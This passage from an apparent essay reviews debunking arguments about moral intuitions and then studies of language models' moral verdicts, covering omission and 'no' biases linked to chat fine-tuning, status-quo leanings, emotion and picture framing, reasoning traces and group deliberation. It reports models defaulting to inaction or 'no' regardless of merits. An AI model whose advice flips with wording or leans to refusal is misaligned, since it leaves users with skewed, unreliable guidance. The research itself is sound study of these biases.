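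This doesn't fully vindicate the deontologists, because intention made no significant difference in the cases without personal force. However, when the researchers reanalysed 19 older dilemmas, they found that people rated intended harms lower than side effects overall, and also on average in the cases without personal force (3.58 compared with 4.25). It is therefore unclear how much people care about intention alone.

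**How much unreliability this shows.** If the hand push and the distant trapdoor deserve the same verdict, and the groups who judged them were otherwise alike, then the 32-percentage-point difference in approval means that at least 32% of people would get one of the two cases wrong. The other 68% might give both cases the same verdict. This is good evidence that these verdicts are not fully reliable, but it is far from showing that they carry no weight. Greene concludes only that they are "at least somewhat unreliable".

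The experiment also does not show which verdict is wrong. Pushing may seem worse than it is because it triggers an emotional alarm, or using the trapdoor may seem better than it is because it fails to trigger one. A deontologist can accept all the data and conclude that the people who approved of the trapdoor were mistaken.

Berker raises a further problem for the claim that consequentialist intuitions are more reliable. Deontologists accuse consequentialists of ignoring things that matter, such as the fact that the people who gain and the person who loses are separate individuals. If the deontologists are right, this omission makes consequentialist thinking unreliable too.

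### Berker's dilemma and Greene's reply

Berker concludes that anyone who draws a moral conclusion from neuroscience faces a dilemma. They can infer that an intuition is unreliable from the fact that it is emotional, quick or evolved, but this is a poor inference. Or they can add a moral premise about which features matter, but then the argument doesn't need the neuroscience. The argument from morally irrelevant factors would be just as strong if deontological intuitions involved no emotion, or if a single mental process produced every verdict.

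Berker tests this with an imaginary best case for neuroscience. Suppose that a brain area active during blatant errors of logic is also active when people have a certain moral intuition. If the intuition has no visible connection with the error, they should keep it. A brain scan is no reason to start approving of infanticide, for example. If the intuition does rest on the same confusion, the confusion discredits it, and philosophers can recognise that without the scan. On his view, philosophers can use neuroscience to decide where to look for a mistake, but not to justify calling something a mistake.

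Greene agrees that the argument needs a moral premise and denies that this makes the science idle. He compares it with an argument about juries:

1. The defendant's race affects juries' decisions in capital cases.
2. Juries in capital cases ought to treat race as irrelevant.
3. Therefore, some of their decisions are unfair.

The second step is a moral claim, but the conclusion also requires evidence for the first. The personal-force argument has the same structure. This is a good answer to anyone who says that *science* contributes nothing to such arguments. It does not refute Berker's narrower claim about neuroscience, because the personal-force experiment was a survey and did not measure anyone's brain. Greene largely accepts this. He says his argument was never essentially neuroscientific and that brain data are one kind of evidence for dual-process theory.

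Greene does use that theory for another purpose, to explain why the fault lies with deontological verdicts. Someone who counts only deaths will judge the push and the trapdoor alike, so personal force must influence people through their intuitions. But a way of thinking can be consistent and still be wrong. Greene concedes that consequentialist reasoning could be completely wrong and deontological intuitions generally right, though imperfect. He also relies on the claim that consequentialist verdicts come from reasoning and not intuition, which Bago and De Neys's results put in doubt.

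### The direct route from psychology to ethics

In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Greene (2014) described two ways in which cognitive science can bear on ethics. One, the direct route, challenges a particular judgement by explaining where it comes from. His example is Joe and Jane, relatives who are separated in childhood, fall in love as adults and take precautions against having children.

1. People are inclined to condemn Joe and Jane because of an emotional response that evolved to prevent birth defects.
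2. Birth defects are not a special risk in their case.
3. There is no other reason to condemn them.
4. If all this is true, people ought not to condemn them.
5. Therefore, people ought not to condemn them.

Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, objects that the evolutionary explanation is unnecessary. If there is a good reason to condemn incest, such as the damage it does to families, that reason holds wherever the revulsion came from. If there is no good reason, people should probably stop condemning it, and the revulsion's origin is again irrelevant. Greene had anticipated a similar objection and said that the third step only closes off other ways of defending the judgement, so that its defender has to confront the evolutionary explanation.

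Who is right depends on whether an intuition is itself a reason to believe something. Lott says that an inclination to condemn cannot justify condemnation. However, Foot and Thomson both treated intuitions about cases as evidence before they had found a principle to support them, much as people trust their eyesight until they learn that something is wrong with it. For anyone who trusts intuitions in this way, learning where an intuition came from can remove a reason they previously had. Lott's objection is much stronger against people who never thought a bare intuition was a reason to believe anything.

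### The indirect route: unfamiliar problems

Greene's indirect route is a more general argument against relying on intuition. He compares the mind to a camera with quick but inflexible automatic settings and a slower, more flexible manual mode.

1. Automatic responses work well only if trial and error has shaped them, through genes, culture or personal experience.
2. Therefore, people should rely less on automatic responses, and more on conscious reasoning, when they face problems with which they have inadequate experience.
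3. The footbridge case and many disputed moral questions are problems of this kind.
4. Deontological verdicts on these problems depend more on automatic responses, and consequentialist ones depend more on conscious reasoning.
5. Therefore, people should trust deontological verdicts on these problems less.

Greene calls the second step the No Cognitive Miracles Principle, because reliable instincts about unfamiliar problems would be a kind of miracle. The principle is appealing partly because it does not assume any particular moral theory. In his 2010 notes, Greene gives the example of global warming. People disagree about what would count as solving it well, but nobody's instincts can have been shaped by past successes, because humanity is facing the problem for the first time.

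It is much harder to say which problems are unfamiliar. A problem is unfamiliar in this sense if people have *inadequate* experience with it, even if they have discussed it a lot. To know whether their experience is adequate, we would have to know how well their responses work, and in ethics that seems to require knowing some of the right answers. Dale, in *Neurons and normativity*, examines this difficulty and asks whether moral problems can be classified as unfamiliar at all.

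Greene offers two rough signs that a moral problem is unfamiliar. One is that recent cultural developments created it. The other is that people disagree about what to do although they do not seem to disagree about the non-moral facts. But if disagreement is a warning sign, it applies to both sides, so a consequentialist who relies on an intuition that more lives matter more than fewer should also become less confident.

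The claim that the trolley case is new is also in tension with the evolutionary account. According to Singer and Greene, the aversion to pushing someone evolved because close-range violence is one of the oldest problems humans have faced. Greene could reply that killing one person to stop a trolley from killing five is new, even if pushing people is not. But any case is new if it is described in enough detail, so he would need to explain which description matters.

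The fourth step can be questioned even if deontological verdicts usually start from intuition. Conscious reasoning needs premises. One person may reason from the claim that it is better to save more lives, and another from the claim that nobody may use another person as a tool. Neither premise came from a calculation. Sackris and Dale argue that even if dual-process theory is true, we have no clear reason to prefer one cognitive system to the other as a source of moral knowledge.

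### Whether deontological reasoning is rationalisation

Greene argues that deontological philosophers mostly use reasoning to defend conclusions they have already reached by intuition. In his 2008 chapter, he imagined a woman called Alice who says she likes partners for their wit and kindness. In fact, she likes everyone she dates who is over six feet four and nobody shorter. Her explanation is a rationalisation, because height predicts her preferences and she doesn't mention it. Greene thought deontologists were making the same mistake when they cited rights and duties but were really responding to how close and personal a harm was.

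Lott notices that the comparison with Alice no longer fits Greene's view. Greene has come to accept that people's verdicts also depend on whether the victim is harmed as a means or as a side effect. This distinction underlies the doctrine of double effect, according to which intended harm is harder to justify than merely foreseen harm. Many deontologists cite the doctrine openly, so they are not like Alice. Greene now objects that the doctrine only summarises their intuitions and therefore cannot justify them.

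Lott agrees that a summary of intuitions would be a weak defence of the doctrine, but points out that philosophers have offered more. Warren Quinn argued that harming someone as a means treats them as material for one's own plans, which violates an ideal of free and equal people who act only for purposes they can share. If Quinn is right, the doctrine is justified whatever process first suggested it. It would be doubtful even without dual-process theory if no one could defend it.

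The same automatic responses might explain why Quinn's ideal appeals to people. Lott replies, fairly, that no experiment has shown this, but none has ruled it out either. Peter Königs examined Greene's attempts to give dual-process theory moral significance through arguments from irrelevant factors, from the function of automatic responses and from rationalisation. He concluded that none of them shows how the theory can advance moral thinking.

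### Framing effects

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's argument threatens moral intuitions of every kind. He asks whether anyone can be justified in holding a moral belief without inferring it from something else. In outline, his argument is:

1. Moral intuitions often change with the wording of a case or the order in which people see several cases.
2. Wording and order do not affect whether an act is wrong.
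3. Therefore, many moral intuitions are mistaken because of framing.
4. Someone who knows that a source of beliefs is often mistaken needs independent confirmation before relying on it.
5. Therefore, people who know about framing effects need independent confirmation of their moral intuitions.

If a person would call an act permissible when it comes first in a list and wrong when it comes second, one of those answers must be mistaken. This makes it possible to calculate a minimum error rate without knowing which answer is right. Suppose that 60% of people approve of an act when it comes first and 40% of a similar group approve when it comes second. At least 20% of people would then change their verdict with the order. If half of all people see each order, at least 10% of verdicts are wrong because of the order.

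Whether 10% is enough for the fourth step is debatable. A source that is right nine times out of ten would be very useful, but framing is only one possible cause of error, so the true error rate could be much higher. The rate probably varies between cases. Order may change what people think about a trolley, but it is unlikely to change their view of torturing a child for fun. An intuitionist could therefore keep trusting the stable intuitions. Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that finding out which intuitions are stable is already a way of confirming them.

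His conclusion allows that a belief that needs confirmation may still turn out to be justified, but it counts against relying on a first reaction alone in a difficult case.

### Whether philosophers' intuitions are sounder

Most of these experiments tested members of the public. Philosophers have spent years thinking about such cases and learning to separate relevant details from irrelevant ones. A physicist's hunch about a falling object is usually better than a beginner's, and perhaps a moral philosopher's intuitions are better in the same way. If so, errors by untrained people would give little reason to doubt the intuitions that philosophers use as evidence.

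In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other people similar cases in different orders. The order influenced philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, and it also influenced the principles that philosophers accepted. According to Lott's summary of Greene's discussion, philosophers were more likely to endorse the doctrine of double effect if they had seen a case like the switch before one like the footbridge. Non-philosophers did not show this pattern. Training seems to have made the philosophers better at bringing their principles into line with their verdicts, but the verdicts still depended on the order.

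A second study, published in 2015, gave some participants time to reflect and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case, but this did not reduce the effects of order and wording. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issues, or that they already had a stable opinion about them, were no less affected.

Part of an order effect may come from a reasonable wish to make the second verdict consistent with the first, which is how Greene interprets the results. But someone who adjusts the second verdict to fit the first gives extra weight to whichever case came first. If the experimenter had reversed the order, the same wish for consistency could have led to a different view.

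In these studies, philosophical training apparently did not protect philosophers from order effects, even in trolley cases, which they know unusually well. A claim that it protects them elsewhere would need separate evidence. Training may still help philosophers notice more considerations than other people do, or find better objections to a principle.

### What a successful debunking argument needs

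A debunking argument has to show that the verdict depends on the proposed cause. The personal-force experiment does this fairly well for some verdicts, because it compared nearly identical cases. Most evolutionary accounts have no comparable test. The argument must also give a reason to think that the cause is unrelated to the verdict's truth, and answer any independent defence, such as Quinn's defence of double effect. An argument meant to favour consequentialism must also explain why the same doubts do not apply to consequentialist intuitions. None of the arguments above does this convincingly.

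The argument from order effects comes closest to working without a moral premise. It relies on little more than the claim that contradictory verdicts on the same act cannot both be right, so it does not show which verdict is mistaken. Concluding that the people who reject the push are wrong requires a moral claim about which features of the case matter.

Joyce's argument also faces this problem, even though he rejects all moral judgements together, because whether beliefs that helped people survive are likely to be true depends partly on what the moral truths are. If caring for children and keeping promises are good, evolution led people to some true beliefs. Joyce could object that this assumption relies on the judgements in question. But a similar objection would threaten trust in eyesight, because nobody can check eyesight without relying on the senses at some point.

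An argument can reasonably rely on a moral premise that both sides accept. The argument about juries persuades people because almost everyone agrees that race should not affect a sentence. Consequentialists and deontologists can also agree that personal force does not matter, so both have a reason to be less confident in verdicts that depend on it. To discredit deontological intuitions in general, Greene would need a much stronger premise, such as the claim that harming someone as a means is no worse than harming them as a side effect. Many deontologists reject that claim.

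## Biases in model verdicts and what they show about reliability

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that most of the language models they tested gave different advice depending on whether someone asked "should I leave?" or "should I stay?". Consequentialists and deontologists can agree that good advice does not depend on this wording. The researchers ran four studies, three of them with human participants for comparison, and asked the models either to advise someone or to answer as a participant would.

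### The four studies

The first study gave 22 problems to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models that have since been replaced: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Nine were collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The other 13 were moral dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide.

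In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that this depended on whether altruism required action. The models chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time on average when it meant changing nothing, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people, but about half the time when it meant taking action. People chose it about half the time in both situations, so most of the models' extra altruism may be a preference for leaving things as they are.

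In the moral dilemmas, the models again usually endorsed doing nothing, showing a stronger omission bias than people. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that they did so whether or not acting would break a moral rule. In terms of the CNI model, this looks more like a general preference for inaction than sensitivity to norms.

The second study, with 474 new participants, found the omission bias again. It also found that most of the models, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception.

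The third study used everyday problems adapted from *Am I the Asshole?* posts, with 491 participants, and the models again showed both biases. For people, the wording made an average difference of 4.6 percentage points. 404 Media reports differences of 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models, so even the least affected model was about twice as sensitive to wording as people were.

In the last study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. One had completed only its initial training on text, one was the ordinary chatbot, and one, Centaur, had been trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases.

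This is decent evidence that fine-tuning for chat produced the biases, but it comes from one family of models. A model that has only learned to continue text may barely be answering the question, and answers close to chance would show no bias either. Centaur is a better control because it also went through fine-tuning. But it learned to reproduce people's choices, so it is not surprising that it lacks a bias people don't have. The comparison also doesn't show which part of chat fine-tuning is responsible. Maier, one of the three researchers, blames the practice of training models on what companies and users consider good behaviour for a chatbot.

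### Separating the two biases

Someone who answers "no" to "will you step in?" may be reluctant to step in or may tend to say "no". To tell these apart, researchers need to vary what counts as acting and, separately, which option "no" selects. In a dilemma that 404 Media uses as an illustration, a person has an important call and their roommate is having a serious problem. In one situation, the person is already on the call and would have to leave it to help. In the other, the call hasn't started, and the person is already sitting with the roommate.

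The last column of the table is for an imaginary model that helps 60% of the time overall. Its omission bias moves 15 percentage points from whichever option requires action to the other option. Its bias towards "no" moves 10 points to whichever option "no" selects.

| Situation | Question | "No" means | Model helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave the call? | Not helping | 35% |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | Helping | 55% |
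| With the roommate | Do you leave for the call? | Helping | 85% |
| With the roommate | Do you stay with the roommate? | Not helping | 65% |

On average, the model helps 45% of the time when helping requires action and 75% of the time when it requires staying put. This 30-point gap measures the omission bias. The model helps 50% of the time when "yes" means helping and 70% of the time when "no" does, and this 20-point gap measures the yes–no bias. A researcher who asked only the two questions that begin "Do you leave" would find a 50-point gap and might attribute all of it to omission bias.

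### Larger tests of the preference for inaction

The largest test of omission bias in models has this problem. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) rewrites ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios in pairs. In one pair, a friend can put a badly injured deer out of its misery. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, which the paper counts as omission bias. It counts two "yes" answers as action bias. A model that answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other favours the same outcome in both versions.

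Larger models answered "no" to both questions in a pair less often than smaller ones from the same family. The share fell from 55% to 30% between Gemma 3 12B and 27B, from 49% to 11% between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and from 27% to 17% between Qwen3.5 9B and 27B. For GPT-4o-mini it was 45%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a low omission bias, answering "no" to both questions in only 6% of pairs, but it answered "yes" to both in 23%. Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent model, with answers that favoured the same outcome in 84% of pairs.

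In every pair, "no" also means inaction, so a model with only a bias towards "no" would get a high score for omission bias. The percentages also depend heavily on which scenarios the researchers used. They kept the 218 of 657 pairs in which a language model playing supporters of five ethical theories reached opposing conclusions. The eight models averaged about 30% on these pairs and about 17% on a random sample of all 657.

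It is also debatable whether two "no" answers are a mistake. Someone might think that ordering a killing is worse than failing to prevent one, much as Foot thought the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. That person could consistently refuse both to give the order and to interfere. Two "yes" answers are much harder to defend. They mean having the deer killed if the friend is waiting and saving it if the friend is about to act.

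A preference for existing arrangements also appears in newer models. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study in which Seth Wynes and two colleagues at the University of Waterloo gave six chatbots policy trade-offs. One was whether to pause wind turbines during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but advised keeping it when it was already policy and the user asked about repealing it. Across all the trade-offs, the chatbots supported a plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. Two models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

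Some of this caution may be sensible, because changing a policy has drawbacks of its own. In the turbine example, a tendency to say "no" would also produce both answers.

### Adding an emotion

Emotion plays a large part in both Haidt's and Greene's accounts of human moral judgement. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested whether mentioning an emotion changes a model's verdict. They took 4,678 situations from *Am I the Asshole?* on which people's views differ, and had GPT-5.1 write one version of each with a positive emotion and one with a negative emotion. For example, a statement that the narrator is buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter would begin with "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse". Seven models then rated every version from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

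Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four. In one group, the narrator expects her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it's their anniversary, it's her birthday, his brother has died, or she cheated on him. The first two reasons are reasonable and the others are not. They gave all four claims the same emotion and counted a flip if the unreasonable claims then got a higher average rating than the reasonable ones.

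| Model | Rating change, positive emotion | Rating change, negative emotion | Flips, positive | Flips, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |

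The rating changes were measured on the everyday situations and the flips on the groups of claims. Saim and Jiang summarise the flips as reversals of up to 20% of binary moral judgements. The 20% figure comes from one small model under negative emotions, and it counts reversed rankings, not changes from "right" to "wrong" on a single case. The more capable models reversed only 3 to 4% of rankings.

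An emotion can cause a flip only if it changes some of the four ratings more than others. This may sometimes be reasonable. Remorse makes more sense from someone who has cheated than from someone with an anniversary, and a reader may take it as a sign that the cheater knows she did wrong. Remorse made the models more lenient, although it is a negative emotion, and relief tended to make them stricter. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the models are rating the act or the person, because remorse can improve our opinion of a person without making the act permissible.

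Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show these systematic shifts, based on four annotators who rated 100 situations. On average, the annotators became slightly more lenient with either kind of emotion, but they disagreed with one another, and one showed the same pattern as most of the models. Four people are too few to establish how people in general respond.

### Showing the dilemma as a picture

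In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models that accept both images and text each dilemma in three forms. The first was a short written description, and the second was a picture in the style of a computer game with the description printed inside it. For the third, the model wrote a detailed caption of the picture and copied out its text, then decided from those words alone. Because the caption also describes the extra detail in the scene, that detail cannot explain why a model decides differently from the caption and from the picture.

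In one part of the study, acting would save some people and sacrifice others, in ratios from one saved for every ten sacrificed to ten saved for every one. With the written description, LLaMA 3.2 90B acted about 10% of the time at the worst ratio and 60% at the best. With the picture, it acted 30 to 35% of the time whatever the ratio. LLaVA 1.6 34B rarely acted on the written description but nearly always acted on the picture, even when that meant sacrificing ten people to save one. Captions mostly gave results similar to the written description. Qwen3-VL 32B was more consistent across descriptions, captions and pictures than the 8B version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception to the general pattern.

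Preferences between kinds of victim also weakened with pictures. The models no longer clearly favoured humans over animals or children over adults. Yet Yang and colleagues estimated that, in a trolley case, the victims' characteristics accounted for 95% of the influence on Qwen3-VL 8B's decisions with pictures, up from 58% with captions. Both results can be true because the percentages are shares of a total, so the share for characteristics can grow just because the number of lives matters less.

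Yang and colleagues suggest that pictures trigger something like intuition and bypass deliberation. A simpler possibility is that the models use text less well when they read it from a picture. The researchers checked that all six models could copy out the text with over 95% accuracy, but a model that can copy a number when asked may still fail to use it in a decision.

Most of the other experiments test whether irrelevant factors change a model's verdicts. Here, the verdicts stopped depending on the number of lives, which nearly everyone considers relevant.

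### How much error inconsistency implies

As with order effects in people, changed verdicts set a minimum for a model's error rate even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose a model judges 100 cases, each in two morally equivalent wordings, and its verdict changes in 24 of them. If each case has exactly one right answer, at least one of the two verdicts in each of those 24 cases is wrong. The model has therefore made at least 24 errors in 200 verdicts, an error rate of at least 12%.

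In general, let *f* be the flip rate, and let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the shares of cases that the model gets wrong in each wording. Every flip contributes at least one error, so

$$e_1 + e_2 \geq f \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} \geq \frac{f}{2}$$

Changing the point of view of *Am I the Asshole?* posts flipped 24% of verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment. If each case has one right answer, at least one of the two verdicts in every flipped pair is wrong, which would imply an average error rate of at least 12%. This holds whether the wording or random sampling caused the flips. Researchers need to subtract sampling noise from the 24% only when they want to attribute flips to the wording.

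The bound applies to the average over both wordings. Suppose everyone who asks for advice writes in the first person. Their error rate from this cause could be zero, if all the errors occur in the third-person versions, or 24%, if they all occur in the first-person versions. The flip rate alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

**Equivalent wordings.** The calculation fails if the two versions differ in a way that matters morally. A policy already in force differs from a new one, so the gap between 70% and 34% in the Waterloo study does not translate directly into an error rate. Questions that look like opposites may also not be. 404 Media describes the wordings in the everyday dilemmas as "AITA for doing X?" and "AITA if I don't do X?". Someone who thinks both choices are acceptable can answer "no" to each without contradiction, just as Thomson held in 1985 that the bystander may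 throw the switch but need not. Answering "no" to both "do you leave the call?" and "do you stay on the call?" would be a contradiction. Part of the models' yes–no gap could therefore arise because they treat many choices as optional. People would have to do this much less, since the same change of wording moved them by only 4.6 points.

Some dilemmas may have several acceptable answers, with none better than the rest. If two patients have equally good claims to a kidney, a model that picks one patient today and the other tomorrow has made no error, though it may still mislead by sounding certain. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) reports that researchers led by a team at Penn State found chatbots expressing unwarranted confidence in such choices. In such cases, how often a model changes its verdict would be evidence about its confidence, not about whether its verdicts are correct.

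The recorded verdict must also be the one the model gave. If software misreads a gently worded reply, it can record a flip that never happened.

Consistency, by contrast, doesn't establish that any verdict is right. If only two verdicts are possible, exactly one is wrong in each flipped case, and the average error rate is

$$\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} = \frac{f}{2} + b$$

where *b* is the share of cases that the model gets wrong in *both* wordings. Flip rates contain no information about *b*, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 − *f*. With a flip rate of 24%, the average error rate is therefore between 12% and 88%. With a flip rate of zero, it is between 0% and 100%. LLaVA's answers to the pictures were almost perfectly consistent across ratios, and hardly anyone would approve of sacrificing ten people to save one.

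Reducing inconsistency lowers only the minimum amount of error. A developer who trained a model only to give matching answers could lower *f* without changing the average error, or could even raise the error by making the model wrong both times where it had previously been right once.

### Whether an origin in fine-tuning debunks a verdict

Suppose a chatbot advises against reporting a colleague, and the user then learns that fine-tuning biased the chatbot towards "no". Philosophers have written a good deal about debunking arguments against human intuitions, but very little philosophical work seems to apply these arguments to the verdicts of language models.

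In IBM's *The AI ethics illusion*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone makes a common informal argument that what people see in chatbots is not moral reasoning, because the models predict plausible continuations of text. Even if he is right about how models produce verdicts, that doesn't settle whether the verdicts are right. If a model only reproduced patterns in moral writing, the quality of its verdicts would depend on how wise the writers were about the question at hand.

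An argument from fine-tuning alone would also cast doubt on too many verdicts. The same kind of training may be part of why an assistant says that a driver should wait for a pedestrian. The fact that raters preferred that verdict is no reason to doubt it, since they may have preferred it for good reasons. Evidence would discredit a verdict if it showed that the training rewarded the verdict regardless of the merits of the case.

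Reversing a question can expose the yes–no bias. If a chatbot says "no" both when a user asks whether to report a colleague and when the user asks whether to keep quiet, neither answer depended on the merits. This test requires no knowledge of fine-tuning, much as Berker argued that philosophers can recognise a confusion without a brain scan. Knowing that the bias comes from fine-tuning explains it and gives researchers a reason to look for it in other chatbots with similar training, but adds little to the case against a particular verdict once someone has tried both wordings.

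How much a bias should lower a user's confidence depends on both the strength of the bias and which answer the model gives. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are right equally often, and that a model answers "no" in 90% of the cases where "no" is right but also in 60% of those where "yes" is right. Its "no" answers are then right 60% of the time, which makes them weak evidence but not worthless. Its "yes" answers are more trustworthy, at 80%, because it answers "yes" in only 10% of the cases where "no" is right.

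Omission bias is harder to discredit in this way. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people rely on biases successfully in many circumstances, and suggests judging a bias by how well it performs in practice. For example, a chatbot that has heard only one side of a quarrel might reasonably hesitate to recommend an irreversible step. This defence doesn't extend to the bias towards "no", which can favour either leaving or staying, depending on how the question is worded. The defence is also hard to apply in ethics, where people who disagree about a verdict may also disagree about what counts as good performance.

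### Agreement between models

A user who doubts one chatbot may ask several others. If five models each give the right verdict 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 84% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority will be right no more often than one model.

Models probably do not err independently. Developers train them on overlapping text and fine-tune them with similar methods, and several share the same biases. ScholarPeer reports that in the Waterloo study of policy advice, only 6.2% of the variation in answers depended on which chatbot gave them.

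GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 shared strong preferences in Scherrer and colleagues' survey. This could have happened because they were trained similarly or because all three were right. Their answers would be correlated in either case, so high agreement alone does not prove that models share an error. People who grew up in the same culture also do not form their moral judgements independently, although they at least have different life experiences.

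Users can rule out some shared causes of agreement between models by varying the question. If five models recommend staying whether the user asks "should I stay?" or "should I leave?", a bias towards "no" cannot explain their agreement. Omission bias still could, since staying may be what happens if the user does nothing.

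## What explicit reasoning does to a model's verdict

If a model uses a reasoning trace to work through the merits of a case before it answers, the wording of the question should affect its verdict less. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this on four reasoning models that developers have since replaced: o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B, and Claude with extended thinking.

### Whether reasoning makes verdicts more stable

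Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models with reasoning traces 1,200 versions of posts from *Am I the Asshole?*, most of them reworded, and asked for verdicts in several formats. Overall, 19.4% of the verdicts changed, and the rate ranged from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B. Models without traces had changed 22 to 28% of their verdicts between one structured format and another. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that explicit deliberation does not remove verdicts' dependence on format.

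The results support that conclusion, but they don't show whether reasoning helps a little. The figures for models without traces come from 100 unaltered posts, while those for reasoning models come from all 1,200 versions. The paper treats the 19.4% as sensitivity to format, but it also reports the four models' rates for each type of rewording. Some of the changes may therefore be due to rewording and others to sampling noise.

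Comparisons between models from the same company are inconclusive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 13% of its verdicts when it had to explain first and 11% when the instructions moved to the system message, but Claude with extended thinking changed 18.3%. DeepSeek V3 changed 27% and 19% in the same two conditions, and DeepSeek R1 changed 18.7%.

Sauter and Schirmer, who had switched reasoning traces off for their main experiment, found that reasoning made only a marginal difference in their scenarios. But results for one company's models may not apply to another's. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) examines whether the "thinking modes" that different companies offer are comparable.

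Asking for an explanation before the verdict is a simple way to make an ordinary model reason first. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's format test, this changed 22.8% of verdicts, but the share that blamed only one side fell only from 71.0% to 67.2%, so most of the changes offset one another on this measure. Reasoning first seems to change the verdict in close cases in both directions, with a slight overall move towards blaming both sides or neither.

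### Traces that re-check the conclusion

Models sometimes re-check a verdict in their reasoning traces by testing the conclusion against the facts, reconsidering their first leaning, or trying another interpretation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva looked for such re-checking in 9,831 traces from the three models that reveal them. Two people labelled a sample of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the full set, marking 45.8% of the traces as containing re-checking.

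Verdicts were less stable when a model's reasoning included re-checking. When a model re-checked in all three formats, its verdicts agreed across formats 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never re-checked. QwQ-32B, which re-checked in 63% of its traces, was the least stable model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call its reasoning performative because the model kept interrupting itself with "but wait" without settling on a consistent conclusion.

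Re-checking may still help despite this correlation. Suppose a model's verdicts agree across formats in 80% of easy cases, and would agree in only 30% of hard cases without re-checking. If the model re-checks only the hard cases and this raises agreement there to 40%, re-checking has helped, but a researcher would still see 40% agreement with it and 80% without it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also think that difficult posts trigger re-checking, because different models tended to re-check on the same posts. For a user, a trace with a lot of re-checking is probably a sign that a different format could have produced another verdict.

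### Models that deliberate together

Developers increasingly have several models discuss a problem before answering. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects moral verdicts in GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B and two reasoning models, Qwen3 32B and QwQ. Each model judged dilemmas alone and in groups of two or three copies of itself. The copies discussed each dilemma for six rounds, tried to agree, and rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each copy then reflected privately and gave a final rating.

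Groups gave more consequentialist verdicts than single models in personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, but not in impersonal ones, such as the switch case. In personal dilemmas, being in a group raised the log-odds of a higher rating by 0.594, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. If a single model rated a sacrifice above 4 in 30% of its answers, a group would do so in about 44%. When each model was estimated separately, the effect was largest for Gemma 3 (1.65, which would raise 30% to 69%) and smallest for GPT-4.1 (0.57), for which it was significant only in groups of three.

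Every member of these groups was a copy of the same model, so the groups did not pool different opinions. Group members also had six rounds to reconsider, while the single models just reflected and answered. The shift might therefore come from reconsidering repeatedly and have little to do with being in a group. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by having one copy reconsider the case six times by itself.

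Human groups also give more consequentialist verdicts than individuals. Rokosz and colleagues found in 2025 that this shift came entirely from greater sensitivity to consequences, which is the C in the CNI model. Keshmirian and colleagues gave their models the same kind of scenarios. Averaged over all six models, the groups' ratings rose significantly only for actions that both had the better outcome and respected the norm (p = 0.045). Keshmirian and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, as in people.

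The CNI model itself fits this interpretation poorly. The imaginary Group A from the earlier discussion of the model had *C* = 0.2, *N* = 0.5 and *I* = 0.5. If its *C* rose to 0.4, it would act more often whenever acting had the better outcome:

| | *C* = 0.2 | *C* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The norm favours acting | 80% | 85% |
| The norm forbids acting | 40% | 55% |

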